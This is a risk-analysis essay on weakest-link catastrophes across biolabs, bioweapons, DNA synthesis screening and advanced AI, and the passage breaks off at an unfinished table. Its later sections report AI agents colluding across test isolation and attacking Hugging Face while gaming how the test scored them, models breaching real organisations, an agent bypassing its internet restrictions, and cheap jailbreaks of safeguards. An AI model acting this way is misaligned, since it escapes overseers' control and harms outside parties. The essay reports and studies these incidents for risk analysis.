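Suppose one laboratory has an escape every ten years but works only with anthrax, so its chance of starting a pandemic is close to zero. Another has an escape only once every 500 years, but works with a virus that would have a 5% chance of spreading worldwide if it escaped. Its chance of starting a pandemic is 1 in 10,000 a year. The second laboratory is more dangerous even though its escapes are fifty times rarer, so an inspector who considered only the quality of containment would prioritize the wrong laboratory.

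### How many laboratories are there?

Biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) laboratories handle the most dangerous pathogens and have the highest level of containment. Global BioLabs, a project by researchers at King's College London and George Mason University, counted 51 of them in 27 countries in 2023, according to Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds*. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* found that about three quarters of the operating laboratories were in cities and that most new construction was in Asia. *Federal report*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, lists fewer countries with BSL-4 laboratories. It counts 19 countries and Taiwan, with four more countries planning or building them.

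Oversight has not kept up. Global BioLabs rated only seven of the 27 countries "good" at managing biological risks, according to Dark Daily's *Of 27 BSL-4 labs assessed, Global Biolabs ranked only seven*. A year earlier, George Mason University's *Continuing to Track the Labs that Handle the Most Dangerous Pathogens* (2022) said that only three of 26 countries with such laboratories had national policies on dual-use research, which people could also use to do harm. On the GHS Index, which rates countries' readiness for health emergencies, the 2021 world average was 29.6 out of 100 for measures relevant to global biological catastrophes.

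These scores suggest that countries differ a good deal, as the fourth premise requires. But they mostly record which laws and institutions a country has, and those may be a poor guide to what its laboratories do in practice. The federal report that CIDRAP describes compared ten selected members of the G20 with the United States and found that the biosafety guidance of nine had similar key features. So many of the countries that matter most already have similar guidance on paper.

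The United States also shows that safety practices can vary so much within one country that even a country with strict rules can contain the world's least careful laboratory. In 2014, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax because colleagues had not properly killed the samples. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* points out that the Defense Department shipped live anthrax to laboratories in several states and other countries for years, and that unlicensed laboratories have operated in the United States until someone found them by chance. However, accidents are more likely to become public in open societies, so the American record may look worse than others simply because we know more about it.

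The risk from research accidents is mostly a sum across laboratories, because even a very careless one is unlikely to account for most of it. If the 51 laboratories did equal amounts of equally dangerous work, one of them would supply more than half of the risk only if its leak rate were more than 50 times the average of the others. Nobody tracks leaks consistently enough to rule that out. But there are also thousands of laboratories at the next level down, BSL-3, and some of them work with contagious pathogens too, which adds to the risk that a single laboratory would have to outweigh.

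Proposed research on mirror bacteria could be an exception. These bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that they might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and would have few natural predators. Nobody can make them yet, though it may become possible in less than a decade. If the warning is right, and a single escape would be almost certain to spread, the first laboratory to make them would determine the risk for everyone. Many of the scientists who signed the warning had been working towards mirror bacteria, so most of the field may well hold back. But a single group that disagreed could still go ahead, which makes this a case of the unilateralist's curse.

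### State weapons programmes

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned all offensive work on biological weapons since 1975. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, published in 2016, reports that 175 states belong to it. The ban is what Barrett calls mutual restraint, and it comes very close to the weakest-link rule. A state with no weapons programme adds no risk from this source, so if 174 states comply and one does not, the world's risk exactly equals the violator's, which is the largest individual risk. The other 174 cannot lower it by taking more care. If a second state runs an equally dangerous programme, the risk roughly doubles and the strict rule no longer holds.

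Secret violations do happen. The Sverdlovsk plant was operating four years after the convention took effect. According to *Anthrax revisited*, at least eight nations had, or probably had, offensive programmes that included anthrax at some time before the end of the 1990s. The 1975–2016 survey of exposures lists Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in such a programme since the ban, but describes several more as nearly certain. In one possible case, the author Alexander Kouzminov claims that a synthesised virus escaped at Oblivskaya in 1999 and caused a small outbreak.

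A state that breaks the ban could have excellent laboratories and well-trained staff and still be the most dangerous actor, because it makes large quantities of things that nobody else makes. Biosafety training would reduce the chance of an accident but would not change the programme's purpose. Secrecy also makes accidents worse. Soviet officials kept up the story about contaminated meat for years, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

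However, states have a strong reason not to choose weapons that could start a pandemic. A government that released a contagious pathogen would expect it to spread back to its own population, so its own loss in the earlier formula would be very large. Anthrax appeals to weapons programmes partly because it stores well and disperses efficiently. It also rarely spreads from person to person, which lets an attacker use it without infecting his own country and keeps it from causing a pandemic.

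That reasoning is less reassuring in a desperate war, or if a government believes it can protect its own people. It also doesn't rule out an accident with a contagious pathogen that a state keeps as a last resort. Still, the states most likely to break the ban are not necessarily the most likely to cause a pandemic. A single state in breach, the convention's weakest link, sets the whole world's risk only if its programme includes a contagious pathogen.

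### Would an attacker have the skill?

Individuals and small groups have less to lose than governments, and some of them want a catastrophe. So far they have done much less damage than they hoped. In 1984, followers of the Rajneesh movement contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and infected more than 750 people. In 2001, somebody sent anthrax through the American post, infecting 22 people and killing five. According to the Hindustan Times, 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics and cleaning postal buildings cost over $200 million. Neither attack started an epidemic that spread from person to person.

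Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that later released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, tried much harder. It had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with university training in science, and it spent several years trying to use botulinum toxin and anthrax. In 1993 its members released anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but it was a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. The cult turned to chemicals instead. It wanted to kill many people and had ample means, but its biological attacks failed because it lacked the skill.

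Aum's failure is good evidence about the early 1990s, but AI might now supply the skill that its members lacked. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in a randomised trial that used a harmless virus.

Researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

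Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Cell growing succeeded for 68.8% of people with models and 55.3% of those without, and more people with models reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers' best estimate was that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may not have helped.

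The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore evidence against a very large effect but not against a moderate one. However, the participants had advantages that a real attacker would not. Somebody else had set up the laboratory and bought the supplies. The researchers had also simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project.

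The models that the participants used are now well over a year old, so it matters a great deal why they did not help more. If novices fail because they lack hands-on practice, better advice will not help them much, and both groups did rate YouTube as more useful than any single model. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* describes a later analysis of the participants' conversations by the research groups SecureBio and RAND, which found that the models often gave incorrect advice, a problem developers can fix. To the extent that bad advice was the obstacle, the trial's results apply to the models of mid-2025 and are little guide to their successors.

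Developers are more worried about the newer models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the company's safety tests, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a company's assessment of its own product, not a laboratory trial with people. It also concerns well-resourced actors, who are more like Aum Shinrikyo or a state than a student with a laptop. No published trial has repeated the novice experiment with 2026 models.

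Average success rates can also mislead, because the argument is about whether *anyone* succeeds. A real attack would take many more steps than the trial did, so each person's chance of success is presumably far below 5.2%. But many people might try, and AI could raise both the number who try and each person's chance.

### How synthesis screening works

To build a virus without a natural sample, an attacker would almost always need synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls such DNA the best place to stop an attack. In 2002 scientists built a poliovirus from its published sequence with $300,000 of materials, which would now cost less than $1,000.

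In synthesis screening, the supplier compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins before shipping an order. It also verifies the customer's identity and checks that they have a legitimate use for the sequence. It can then fill the order, ask for more information, or refuse and report the customer to the police. The sequence check is cheap because free software exists. The customer check has been more of a burden. IFP cites a study in which it cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer but $1.18 with help from AI. The AI-assisted cost is less than 2% of the price of a typical gene-length order.

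A supplier has little reason of its own to pay even that much for screening. A misused sequence would be difficult to trace back to the company that made it, and no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon. Suppliers that screen also bear a cost that their competitors avoid.

### Does one supplier defeat the others?

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* suggests that engineered pandemics fit the argument, because a single poorly regulated supplier can become a loophole that defeats screening for everyone. An attacker who knows of one supplier that doesn't screen is like a thief who knows which of ten laboratories is easiest to rob. He can go to that supplier, however carefully the others screen.

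IFP argues that the weakest-link view leaves out what happens when attackers don't know which suppliers screen. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets the police track stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one. In American cities that introduced LoJack, car theft fell sharply even though fewer than 2% of cars had one.

A small model shows what each side is assuming. Suppose an attacker picks a supplier at random. A share c of suppliers screen, and those that do catch a fraction e of dangerous orders. Each attempt then succeeds with probability s = 1 − c × e. If a supplier refuses his order, there is a chance r that the attempt ends there, because the police find him or he gives up. Otherwise he tries again. His overall chance of success is

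s / (s + r × (1 − s))

The table takes e as 90% and, in the first two rows, r as 50%.

| Share of suppliers that screen | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He doesn't know who screens | 95% | 90% | 71% | 44% | 18% |
| He knows one that doesn't | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| Refusal has no consequences | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If one supplier out of 200 doesn't screen and the attacker knows which one, his chance of success rises from 18% to 100%. If he doesn't know, it rises by less than one percentage point. So in the same market, screening is a strict weakest-link good if the attacker knows which supplier to use, and close to a summation good if he doesn't.

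The bottom row shows that secrecy is not enough. If suppliers refuse suspicious orders but never report them, an attacker can keep placing orders until a supplier fills one. Partial screening works only if a failed attempt leaves the attacker worse off.

IFP reports a more detailed model with a similar shape, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% adds almost no protection, but protection improves quickly once more than 50% or 60% of suppliers screen. IFP's target is 80%. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, wrote the report. They share the model only on request, so others can't easily check it.

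The comparison with car theft also has limits, because a city benefits from every theft it prevents, even if thousands still occur, whereas one successful release could be enough for a pandemic. In the table, an attacker still has a 44% chance at 80% coverage. IFP accepts that some risk would remain at that level and recommends controls at other points too. The weakest-link view therefore understates the benefit of partial screening, but it is right that such screening can leave a dangerous gap.

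IFP's argument also implies a drawback to publishing a list of suppliers that screen. The list would bring them customers, but it would also help an attacker find suppliers that don't screen. IFP prefers national laws, because everyone then has to assume that any supplier in the country may screen.

### How much of the market screens?

ChinaTalk says that companies with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily, but it doesn't give a source for the figure. The figure is easily confused with IFP's target of getting 80% of *companies* to screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for Sentinel Bio in November, still lists that target as a goal for 2030.

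An attacker's options depend on how many companies screen their orders, rather than on those companies' market share. There are about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA. If ten of them produced 80% of the supply and only those ten screened, an attacker could still choose from about 190 others. IFP says voluntary screening has not reached enough suppliers to make a real difference.

Not all suppliers that screen do it well. IFP reports that several tests, most of them unpublished for security reasons, found screening across the industry inadequate against a determined attacker. A paper in *Science* in October 2025 also reported a weakness in screening software, for which screening companies had already issued fixes.

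### What the law requires

In mid-2026, The Counterfactual's *S3741 and the art of not dying* observed that no country had passed a law requiring suppliers to screen. The United States has since gone furthest, with a policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the policy's main terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders with software that a federal agency has verified, check its customers, report orders that raise concerns, and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

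The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI notes that a supplier which sells only to them still has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would close this gap. One of them, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would have the Secretary of Commerce issue binding rules. A Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), says that experts interviewed by *Science* gave the new policy cautious approval. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the agency responsible would have enough money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the United States and that screening is one of many tools, along with vaccines and better-prepared hospitals.

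The table shows where the law stands, with IFP's figures for each place's share of gene-length suppliers.

| | Share of suppliers | Legal position | Latest information |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | Binding on federally funded buyers, in stages until October 2027 | November 2026 |
| China | 33% | No national requirement, though some large companies screen voluntarily | September 2026 |
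| European Union | 11% | Screening provision in the planned Biotech Act | June 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Not given | Mandatory screening a government priority, not yet a duty | June 2026 |

Even if the United States, China and the European Union all made screening compulsory and every supplier there complied, their rules wouldn't cover the roughly 30% of suppliers based elsewhere. In the model above, an attacker who didn't know which suppliers screened would still have a 54% chance of success. Market pressure may narrow this gap. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted better screening because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects access to the American market to spread screening this way without a treaty.

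### Which route comes closest?

Attacks fit the weakest-link rule most closely, because an attacker looks for the weakest defence. This applies to AI models as well as DNA suppliers. ChinaTalk reports that leading Chinese models perform about as well as Western ones on tests of dangerous biological knowledge but have weaker safeguards. The rule is less exact when attackers cannot tell which defence is weakest, when failed attempts get them caught, or when they lack the skill to use what they obtain. All three conditions currently offer some protection, but the first two depend on policy, and nobody has yet shown how much a lack of skill still limits attackers who can use the latest models.

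A weapons programme fits the rule almost exactly when only one state breaks the ban and works with a contagious pathogen. However, the rule does not measure how likely a catastrophe is. If that state's programme had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one each year, it would determine the world's risk from such programmes, but that risk would be far lower than the combined risk from many careful research laboratories.

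Research accidents fit the argument worst. They can harm everyone, as the 1977 outbreak probably did, but thousands of laboratories contribute to the danger, and the pathogens they choose matter as much as the care they take. Improving only the worst laboratory would leave most of the accident risk in place, whereas a plan to prevent attacks could fail completely if it left out one well-known supplier.

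## How well does advanced AI fit the argument?

In March 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and several partner organisations published *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. One of its sixteen authors, Ben Harack, had already treated AI as a possible weakest-link risk in a 2016 essay. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues find it useful to think of AI safety as a global public good, but they think different parts of it belong to different classes, and they use the same three classes as Barrett.

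Basic precautions and monitoring are the weakest-link part. Blomquist and colleagues want these wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, because unsafe development in one place could endanger people everywhere. They compare this with disease surveillance, which has to cover every country because an outbreak can begin in any of them. Common standards for assessing AI systems are an aggregate effort, like the rules on ozone-damaging aerosol gases, which required cooperation from both the countries that made the gases and those that used them. Best-shot work aims at a technical breakthrough, for example in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification). Everyone could use a breakthrough once one team had made it, so it makes sense to concentrate money on the hardest problems.

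Their reason for the weakest-link part is that unsafe development anywhere could harm everyone. If so, every unsafe developer adds to the danger, but that is true whether risks add up or the worst one sets the level, so it doesn't by itself show that the weakest-link rule applies. The part they treat as aggregate effort, however, does contain a weakest link. They warn that AI developers may move to places with lighter rules, and if moving is easy, the laxest country limits what everyone else's standards can achieve. Which rule applies depends on how a catastrophe would come about. A developer could lose control of its own system, somebody could misuse a model that anyone can download, or a thief could steal a model that its developer meant to keep private.

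### Who is responsible

Blomquist and colleagues worry that describing AI safety as a shared good will weaken responsibility for it. People usually expect the leading AI companies and the governments of leading AI countries to make AI safe, so critics know whom to press. If everyone shares that duty, each party can neglect it more easily. Companies might also spend less on safety research if they had to share the results but pay for the work alone. Poorer countries, meanwhile, could face the same obligations as the rich countries that created the problem, which critics have also complained about in climate agreements.

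Describing AI risk as a weakest-link problem could further dilute responsibility by shifting attention from the leading companies to the most careless developers behind them. Yet Blomquist and colleagues themselves note that most of the risk may originate in a handful of countries.

Experts still place most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, and let them read each other's reasons and change their answers. The experts considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, which is another example of the gap between private and shared losses.

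The experts also gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds new precautions, and a 16.6% chance that competition between developers will. Catastrophic harm meant at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues stress that these percentages summarise expert beliefs and are not measured frequencies.

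Helping the least careful developer might backfire, even if everyone agreed to do it. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI safer often makes it more powerful too. Others could safely give a careless company incident-response procedures or tools that detect harmful content. Research on alignment or reliability is riskier to share, because it might also help the company build a more capable system.

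### Losing control

A developer loses control of an AI system when the system acts against the developer's wishes and the developer can no longer stop it. This risk depends on how carefully the developer trains and runs the system, and precautions taken by rival companies do nothing to contain that system.

Whether such a failure reaches everyone depends on what the system can do. A weak one that got out of its test environment might be no more than a nuisance. One that could copy itself, obtain money and computing power and evade attempts to shut it down might endanger the whole world. As with laboratories and their pathogens, the hazard has two parts:

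hazard = failures of control per year × chance that a failure becomes a global catastrophe

The hazards of different developers add up, so the number of developers also matters. If nine companies could build a dangerous system, one of them would account for more than half of the total risk only if its hazard were more than eight times the average of the others, which is a large difference but not an absurd one. In the example of the 51 high-containment laboratories, one laboratory's hazard would have to be more than fifty times the average of the others.

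Few developers build the most capable models because these need enormous amounts of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that capital spending by the companies with the largest data centres has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Four of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. Few governments, let alone small groups, could match that spending.

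However, concentration doesn't guarantee that careful companies control the computing power. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's ranking, was Colossus 2. Its owner, xAI, has some of the worst marks for safety.

The advantage from computing power is also temporary. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot used only about 1% as many for Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026. Yet on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 and Grok 4 scored 147.4. Epoch calls its estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it is several times too high, a developer with far less computing power matched Grok 4 in about six months. The cost of computing therefore limits who can reach a given capability first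 much more than it limits who can reach it later.

### Misuse of open-weight models

Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, explains why this makes misuse harder to prevent. The developer of a closed model can watch for dangerous requests, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that makes the parameters public permanently loses these options. People can remove the safeguards and run copies on private computers where nobody sees what they do.

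The least careful developer therefore matters a great deal, because once one company lets anyone download its model, safeguards on equally capable models do little to stop a criminal.

Open-weight models lack both the secrecy and the risk of detection that make partial synthesis screening worthwhile. Developers announce these models publicly, and a failed attempt to misuse one on a private computer alerts nobody. Misuse of open-weight models therefore comes close to following the strict weakest-link rule.

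The rule covers only models capable enough to be dangerous. If an open-weight model with a score of 152 is available, another with a score of 148 gives criminals little they didn't already have, whereas one with a score of 158 gives all of them something new. The important measure is how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the gap between open-weight models and the most advanced models had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier. These scores are imprecise, and Kimi K2.6's could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test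 of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

AISI found that the gap on cyber attacks was four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. It did less well in simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. In one 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI is less confident in this comparison because it had few such networks. The networks also lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

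Epoch AI found that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, while AISI found that it had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025. They could both be right, because Epoch AI measured general ability and AISI measured only the ability to carry out cyber attacks.

AISI also warned that its figure might not hold. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber capability AISI had seen, and nobody knew whether open-weight models would catch up as quickly as before. A later test suggests that catching up takes time. According to The Decoder, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot, was better at offensive cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

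Releasing a model makes its capabilities available everywhere, but a catastrophe still requires someone who wants to cause one and can do so with what the model provides. Open-weight models also have benefits. They let people keep their data private and adapt a model to their own needs, and some safety research is impossible without access to the parameters. A conscientious developer could decide that these benefits outweigh the danger. But if several developers face the same decision, they are subject to the unilateralist's curse.

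A closed model can also be the weak link. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to get past the safeguards of four closed models and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300. The announcement's subtitle calls frontier AI "only as safe as its weakest model". That is roughly true for an attacker who can choose freely among models of similar ability. But xAI and Google can still repair their safeguards, which they could not do if they had published the models' parameters.

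### Theft of a closed model

Even if a company keeps its model closed, a thief who copied the parameters could run the model without the company's monitoring and remove its safeguards, much as if the company had published it. Such a theft could result from carelessness by the company or by anyone else who holds a copy, such as a firm that runs its data centres.

This resembles the earlier example of the thief and the ten laboratories, except that some AI companies have more valuable models to steal than others. Suppose three companies have models at the frontier, and a thief has a 2% chance of success at two of them and a 20% chance at the third. He would have a 60% chance at a fourth company, but its model is no better than one he can download for free. He therefore attacks the third company. If the fourth caught up with the leaders without improving its security, his chance of success would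 triple to 60%. The weakest link is the least secure company among those with a model worth stealing, and it could be a company with a good reputation.

The harm from a theft also depends on the thief. A government that stole a model for its own use would probably keep it secret, because sharing it would give up the advantage, so the theft would add one more dangerous actor. A thief who put the model's parameters on the internet would give them to everybody, and no later improvement in security could undo that.

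If open-weight models are only four months behind, such a thief mostly gives criminals a capability a few months early. The theft would be more serious if the company had never intended to release the model, or if open-weight developers could not match it soon. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* notes that in April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos to only a handful of trusted organisations because of how it could be misused. Such a restriction prevents most misuse, but it also makes the model more attractive to thieves.

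### How the companies compare

The argument also requires that developers differ widely in how careful they are. The most comprehensive comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The scores run from 0 to 4.3, and the last three columns show the grades in three of the six categories.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
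|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | F |

The companies clearly differ, and the failing ones come from three continents: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. A plan based on the assumption that the least careful developer is in one particular country would probably miss some of the worst performers.

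But the whole field did badly on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI. The reviewers called even the best efforts "entirely inadequate". If nobody knows how to control such a system, a developer graded D+ may not be much safer than one graded F.

The grades are also an imperfect guide to what companies do. They are based mostly on public documents, along with a survey that the institute sent to each company. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. They took the four lowest places. Not answering may be a sign of carelessness, but a company that takes precautions without publishing them would also get a poor grade. NDTV reports that Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach of releasing open models. None of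 the 37 indicators is specifically about protecting a model from theft.

Tests of the models themselves partly avoid this problem, but they don't always agree with the index. Google DeepMind came third of nine and xAI seventh, yet in FAR.AI's test the safeguards of both companies' models failed for less than $300. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a December comparison of how leading models behave as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. The comparison also found large differences, and open-weight models did worst. In the same month, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests, including when users try common tricks, while still answering harmless ones.

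The least careful developer may therefore differ from route to route. A company with weak safeguards against misuse is not necessarily the one most likely to lose control of a model or have it stolen.

### The incidents of 2026

The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. In the following months, the two companies with the highest grades both disclosed that their agents had got into other organisations' computers without permission.

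The largest incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them.

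Anthropic announced on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly. According to the Anadolu Agency, the tests dated back to April, and harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused most work with its most capable models. Artificial Analysis concluded from such incidents that models pursue any goal they are given persistently and resourcefully, often with harmful side effects.

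The best-graded companies could have such a record even if the least careful developer set the risk for everyone, because a failure is recorded only if somebody notices it and makes it public, and companies differ in how often they do so. Suppose a careful company runs 100,000 agents a year and one in 20,000 goes badly wrong. It has five failures, notices four and reports them all. A careless company runs 10,000 agents, and one in 2,000 goes badly wrong. It also has five failures, but it notices only one and has a 50% chance of reporting it. On average, the careful company has eight times as many recorded failures, although each of its agents is a tenth as likely to fail.

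The index gives some support to this explanation, since Anthropic and OpenAI have two of the three best grades for sharing information. But openness can't be the whole explanation, because Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. A badly configured test is also a mistake, however honestly a company reports it.

In the example, both companies had the same number of failures because the careful one ran ten times as many agents. Leading companies test their models heavily, which helps them find problems but also creates opportunities for accidents. Better isolation during tests would reduce the danger without limiting what the companies learn.

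Greater capability probably played a part too. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported in September on a test in which AISI had switched off some of the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model. In a simulation, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models come from OpenAI, so a difference in care between developers cannot explain the gap, though the models may differ in training as well as ability.

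The incidents therefore count against the strict rule, under which careful developers add nothing to the risk. They don't show that careful developers are as dangerous as careless ones, because nobody knows how many failures other companies have had. They also confirm, on a small scale, that one developer's mistake can harm outsiders, though none of the incidents came close to harming everyone.

### Why a careful developer can be the most dangerous

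The danger a developer poses depends on both how careful it is and how capable its models are, and the companies that lead in one often lead in the other. Anthropic, which has the highest grade for safety, also built Mythos. The Future of Life Institute reports that this model found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in almost every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds.

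The table applies the earlier formula to two imaginary developers. The careless one loses control of a system ten times as often, but at first its systems are much less capable.

| | Failures of control per year | Chance that a failure becomes a global catastrophe | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer with the most capable models | 0.02 | 5% | 0.001 |
| Careless developer with weaker models | 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.0002 |
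| The careless developer after it catches up | 0.2 | 5% | 0.01 |

At first, the careful developer accounts for five sixths of the combined hazard, so reforming the careless one would leave most of the danger in place. Once the careless developer reaches the same capability, it accounts for about ten elevenths. If the careful developer has by then moved on to systems with a 20% chance of turning a failure into a catastrophe, its own hazard has risen to 0.004 and the careless developer's share is about 71%.

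The leading companies may be the most dangerous at first, but a less careful company may become more dangerous within months. The leaders affect how soon that happens, because their methods and the competition they create help others to advance. Releasing a more capable model makes a leader's own failures more serious, and it may also help a careless developer build an equally powerful one sooner.

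A leading company can lower its hazard by withholding a model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests. But withholding a model reduces the risk of misuse more than the risk of losing control, because a company can lose control of a model it has never released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the agent that contacted an outside chatbot was still in training.

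## When does the least careful actor not dominate the risk?

A careless developer with weak AI models can be less dangerous than a careful one with powerful models, and a leaky laboratory that handles only anthrax won't start a pandemic. An actor's carelessness is one of three things that determine its hazard:

hazard = dangerous activity × risk per unit of activity × share of failures that defences do not stop

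Dangerous activity is the amount of work that could go catastrophically wrong, such as experiments with contagious viruses or hours spent running a very capable AI system. The risk per unit of activity depends on the actor's own precautions. Defences are whatever keeps a failure from becoming a catastrophe, such as vaccines or software patches, and other people usually provide them.

The least careful actor has the highest risk per unit of activity, but it accounts for most of the world's risk only if the other two factors don't offset this.

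### Careless actors that do little dangerous work

In the example of ten actors, each did the same amount of dangerous work, and nine ran a 0.1% risk a year while the tenth ran 5%. Suppose the tenth does one fiftieth as much work as each of the others. Its yearly risk is then 5% × 0.02, or 0.1%. It adds the same risk as each of the others, even though its work is still 50 times as risky per unit.

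| Tenth actor's activity, compared with each of the others | Its share of the total hazard | World's risk over 20 years |
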